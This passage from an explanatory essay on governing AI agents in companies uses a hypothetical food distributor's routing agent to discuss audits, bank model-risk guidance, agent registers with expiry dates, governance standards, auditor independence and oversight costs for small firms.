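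4. **Testing.** The auditors try to make the system fail, including with inputs designed to confuse it, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles, agree on repairs with the product team and write a final report. The company then decides whether to launch.

At the distributor, scoping would have raised the question of whether an agent built to "cut the cost of any load" should handle chilled food. Mapping would have brought the engineers, who knew the formula left out heat, together with the logistics staff who knew fish spoils.

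The list of failures comes from a method called failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. With invented scores, the list for the routing agent might look like this.

| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather data missing for a chilled load | 9 | 4 | 9 | 324 |
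| Truck arrives an hour late | 3 | 7 | 2 | 42 |
| Tall truck sent under a low bridge | 10 | 1 | 4 | 40 |

The missing weather data rightly comes first. But ranking failures by the product of their scores puts a late truck above one that hits a bridge, so the distributor should review every very severe failure, regardless of its total score.

Raji and colleagues do not report that the procedure prevented any harm, and they leave open how a company should choose which systems to audit. They also use "internal audit" more loosely than Schuett, who reserves the term for a unit independent of management. Raji and colleagues' auditors help write documents and plan repairs, which is closer to the work of risk and compliance staff. If the same people later told the board that the system was safe, they would partly be judging their own work.

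### What agents have added

Within months of an audit, the routing agent may run on a new version of the vendor's model, have access to the booking system and serve three more depots, whereas a smile detector would usually be unchanged. An audit before launch would cover none of these changes. Later proposals therefore require auditors to check an agent's permissions and tools as well, and to repeat the review when any of them changes.

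Some proposals also make the launch gradual. Cheng and colleagues describe four stages of autonomy, with an agent advancing only after it has proved reliable. The agent first advises people, then plans and acts jointly with them, then carries out limited tasks under review, and finally works more freely within set policies. At the distributor, the agent might spend its first months only suggesting routes, and an auditor could check its results before it advanced to the next stage.

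Others propose assessing agents continuously. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi suggest software that rescores the risk of every interaction, because a risk rating made at launch soon goes out of date.

### How banks check their models

Banks have spent longer than most companies checking software that makes estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. From 2011, the main US guidance on this was SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with new guidance, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

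The new text keeps the main parts of the old one. A bank maintains an inventory of its models, with enough information to understand their individual and combined risks. Models that share data deserve particular attention, since one fault can affect them all. The bank validates each model, usually before first use, by examining its design and comparing its estimates with actual outcomes. It keeps monitoring the model afterwards, because customers and markets change.

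This would work well for the distributor's delay forecast. Someone examining the design would ask which inputs it uses and might notice that temperature is missing. Comparing forecasts with outcomes over many trips would show whether the forecast is accurate, which a single late truck cannot do. If the forecast gave each of 2,000 trips a 5% chance of delay, about 100 should have arrived late. If 160 did, chance is a very unlikely explanation and the forecast needs repair.

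The agencies also expect "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough influence to get them fixed. Internal audit checks whether the validators do their job properly, rather than repeating the validation.

The 2026 guidance is looser than its predecessor, SR 11-7. Under SR 11-7, regulators expected banks to review each model at least once a year, generally using validators who had neither built the model nor used it. The new guidance leaves the timing to the bank and bases the quality of validation on rigour "rather than on organizational structure". It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

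The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-moving. It also excludes simple rule-based software. If the distributor were a large bank, the guidance would cover its delay forecast and perhaps its optimiser, but not the agent that sent the truck south. The agencies planned a request for information about banks' use of such systems (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). In May, the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman said banks were relying on their existing risk frameworks for AI (Quartz, 2026).

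The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots and agents. Its sixteen components include permitted uses, vendors, testing and internal audit. Their central principle is that controls should depend on the consequences of a failure, not on how advanced the technology is. The OCC explains that a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By this reasoning, the routing agent belongs in a high-risk group because it can move $400,000 of fish without being asked.

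The OCC's supervisory framework helps examiners decide what to look at but sets no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, now have their own questions, document lists and risk tiers for inspecting AI, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

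Even without binding rules, a bank's validators and the managers who might prefer to ignore them know that an examiner may ask to see the validation work. No examiner visits the distributor's routing department, but its insurer could play a similar role by asking for validation reports before it renews the cargo policy.

### Agents that outlive their purpose

An agent register lists a firm's AI agents, much as a bank's inventory lists its models, and records each agent's owner, purpose, permissions and retirement date. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) explains why a retirement date matters: "The agent stores the instruction, not the purpose".

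Suppose a planner at the distributor sets up a small agent in January that sends chilled trucks south whenever the northern pass closes. The planner wants to keep fish out of the snow, but the agent has only the rule about the pass. In April the planner moves to the purchasing department. In July a landslide closes the pass, and the agent follows its rule and sends the fish into the desert.

Under Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal, the planner would write one line stating the agent's purpose, such as "keep chilled loads moving when snow closes the northern pass". The agent would get only the permissions needed for that purpose, and it would stop on an expiry date unless someone renewed it. An expiry date of 31 March would have prevented the loss of the fish in July. If the planner's successor had considered renewing the agent, the word "snow" would have shown them that it wasn't needed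 in summer.

Agents can lose their owners quickly. If a firm has 200 agents and 15% of owners leave or change jobs each year, 30 agents lose their owner in the first year. After three years, if nobody reassigns them, 77 have no owner. If each agent expires yearly, with the dates spread evenly over the calendar, an agent that loses its owner runs for another six months on average, so about 15 run without an owner at any time. The firm could reduce that further by having its personnel system alert someone whenever an owner leaves or changes jobs.

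Automatic expiry can be dangerous. If an agent that monitors trailer temperatures stops because its owner was on holiday and didn't renew it, nobody may notice the next trailer that gets too warm. For such agents, the register should send a warning to a second person well in advance, and somebody should take over the task before the agent stops.

An agent register lists only the agents that somebody declared. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi describe a review of 20 US federal agencies that were supposed to keep AI inventories, in which only five had comprehensive information on every use. A company can look for undeclared agents by comparing its register with access keys, network traffic and bills from AI providers, which do not depend on staff remembering to fill in a form. If an agent appears in the bills but not in the register, the company needs to assign it an owner or shut it down.

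Nobody has good figures on how common such agents are. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations reported discovering unapproved agents at work, and only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old ones. They warn that a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey and that readers should treat its numbers as rough. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi also report a figure of 82%, from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Token Security, but describe it as organisations' confidence in governing their agents. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a Cloud Security Alliance survey too. The matching percentages may be a coincidence, or one of the papers may have mislabelled the figure.

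### ISO, NIST and Singapore

A distributor that wanted a ready-made programme could use one of three well-known documents. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework the same year. In January 2026, Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, the first government framework specifically for agents.

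| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a deployer does | Sets an AI policy, assigns roles, assesses risks and effects on people, runs internal audits, corrects faults | Governs, maps, measures and manages its AI risks | Limits agents' powers in advance, sets points for human approval, tests and monitors agents, informs and trains users |
| Specific to agents | No | No | Yes |
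| Binding by itself | Only on firms that choose to claim conformity | No | No |
| Certificate | Yes, from an outside certifier | No | No |
| Reviews each decision | No | No | No, though some actions need approval |

The ISO standard is the most demanding of the three in one respect, because an outsider can find that a firm does not meet it. The firm must audit itself at planned intervals, and senior managers must review the results. A certifier then checks the system, usually through shorter yearly visits and a full reassessment after three years.

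But the certificate covers how a firm manages AI, not the quality of any particular system. The firm also chooses the scope. The distributor could certify the department that runs its customer chatbot and leave out routing, so a customer concerned about fish deliveries should ask to see the scope rather than rely on the logo alone. Even if routing were included, a certifier might read a few decision records to see whether the procedures work, but would not check whether each truck took a sensible route.

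The NIST framework lets each firm choose from a wide range of practices, so firms can start using it easily and are unlikely to fail it. Singapore's recommendations come closest to what would have prevented the loss of the salmon, because a firm that followed them would have had to consider which loads the agent could move and when it had to ask for approval.

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi argue that frameworks like those of ISO and NIST only set policy and have no mechanism to enforce it while an agent is running. This is broadly fair, although ISO's suggested controls include keeping event logs. Their table also lists both frameworks as not covering agents, which is too harsh, since an agent is an AI system and the general requirements apply to it. The distributor would still have to translate the general requirement to manage risk into a specific temperature limit in its dispatch software.

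### Whether any of this reduces harm

Schuett looked for high-quality studies of whether the three lines model helps organisations keep risks at an acceptable level and found none. The research on internal audit alone is a little better. In a study of 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited business units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. Other studies link internal audit to stronger financial controls and better fraud detection.

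The German result is encouraging but weak. It measures what managers felt, and managers who have just spent weeks answering an auditor's questions may want to believe that the audit helped. Auditors also tend to visit the riskiest units first, and if a unit was having an unusually bad year, its risk would probably have fallen without an audit.

Banking offers firmer evidence because losses are easier to measure than feelings. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, using factors such as the chief risk officer's standing and the experience of the board's risk committee. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. The study does not prove that a risk committee would make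 a reckless bank safe, since cautious banks may be more likely to empower their risk managers and to lend carefully. But it does suggest that how much power risk staff have matters more than whether a bank has them.

Nobody appears to have done a comparable study for AI agents. Schuett doubts that results from other industries would carry over to AI companies, which focus on research and create broader risks. This doubt applies less to a food distributor that uses an agent, because its losses from spoiled fish are much like those it had before adopting the agent.

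### Paperwork in place of control

The most damaging objection is that all these structures can exist on paper without controlling where the agent sends the trucks. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on sociologists' work from the 1970s, which found that organisations adopt respectable procedures to look legitimate and then carry on as before. A committee may meet every month without changing a decision. Extra layers can even make oversight worse. Schuett quotes critics of the three lines model who say that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", and each group may check less carefully if it relies on the others.

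Surgical checklists are a good example of how much a tool's effect depends on how people use it. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals in different countries, the death rate after operations fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when surgical teams introduced a safety checklist. Ontario later required its hospitals to use one. A 2014 study of 101 of them found no significant fall in deaths, even though nearly all reported using the checklist. Researchers still disagree about why, but a checklist may help less when teams fill it in because they have to than when they want to use it.

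Schuett replies that such failures come from poor implementation and do not discredit the model. This is partly true, but if every failure counts as poor implementation, no failure could ever count against the model.

Rosenbacke and colleagues give a better answer by demanding evidence that controls work. They ask a company for a named decision-maker, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a way to stop the system that someone has used or tested. The distributor's auditor could run two such tests with little paperwork, and the distributor could fail both. In the first, the auditor would send a test load of fish with no forecast through a copy of the dispatch system and see whether the system blocks the route. In the second, the auditor would ask the supervisor one night to suspend the agent and would time how long that takes.

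A high count of stopped decisions could mean that reviewers are alert or that the agent makes bad decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count decisions that changed after a challenge. Managers could inflate that count too, by letting reviewers win arguments about trivial matters, so an auditor should read a sample of the changes. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, and the paper reports no trial of its proposals. Its tests are still worth adopting because a firm can try them in an afternoon.

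### Auditors on the payroll

Companies pay the internal auditors who audit them. Schuett acknowledges that in other industries, people often see internal auditors as arriving too late and siding with management. Rosenbacke and colleagues add the example of Enron, whose outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from the company and signed its accounts before both collapsed.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues measured the problem in a field experiment, described in 2013, in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck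 some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so they cannot say how much the source of the money mattered. But the result is the best available evidence that the way a firm hires and pays its checkers affects what they find. The trial is also a counterexample to Schuett's view that randomised trials of organisational changes are infeasible, since it tested a change in auditing and found an effect on the harm itself.

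The distributor cannot pay its internal auditor from a public fund, but its board can hire the auditor, set the pay and approve any dismissal, so that the head of logistics has no influence over these decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement at NASA, where a separate team with its own managers, budget and technical judgement checks software on which astronauts' lives depend. For the distributor, technical independence would mean that the auditor can rerun the agent rather than ask the engineers for the results.

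An internal auditor who is independent of the managers still works for the company, whose interests may differ from those of outsiders. Even if the auditor reported every spoiled load, the board might accept a few a year in exchange for cheaper routes, and the salmon's buyer would never hear of it. Customers who want protection from that choice need an outside auditor, a regulator or a contract with heavy penalties for spoiled fish.

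### The cost for small firms

An auditor who costs $120,000 a year would have to prevent a loss like that of the salmon, a net $394,000, about once every three years to cover that cost. That might be possible at a distributor with thousands of chilled loads, but not at a firm with twelve trucks. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that large organisations absorb the fixed costs of oversight most easily, and that lighter rules and shared services would reduce smaller organisations' disadvantage but not remove it.

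A small firm can separate duties without having separate departments. The owner of the trucking business might run the agent, the bookkeeper might compare its predicted savings with the insurance claims each month, and an outside specialist might visit five days a year. At $1,500 a day, the visits would cost $7,500 a year, so preventing one loss of the size described earlier would pay for more than 50 years of visits. Five days are not enough to check everything, so the specialist should concentrate on the few permissions that could ruin the firm.

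The bookkeeper may find it hard to challenge the owner, and a chart of responsibilities will not change that. If the firm cannot pay anyone to check the agent, it can have the agent suggest routes for expensive loads and let the owner choose the route.
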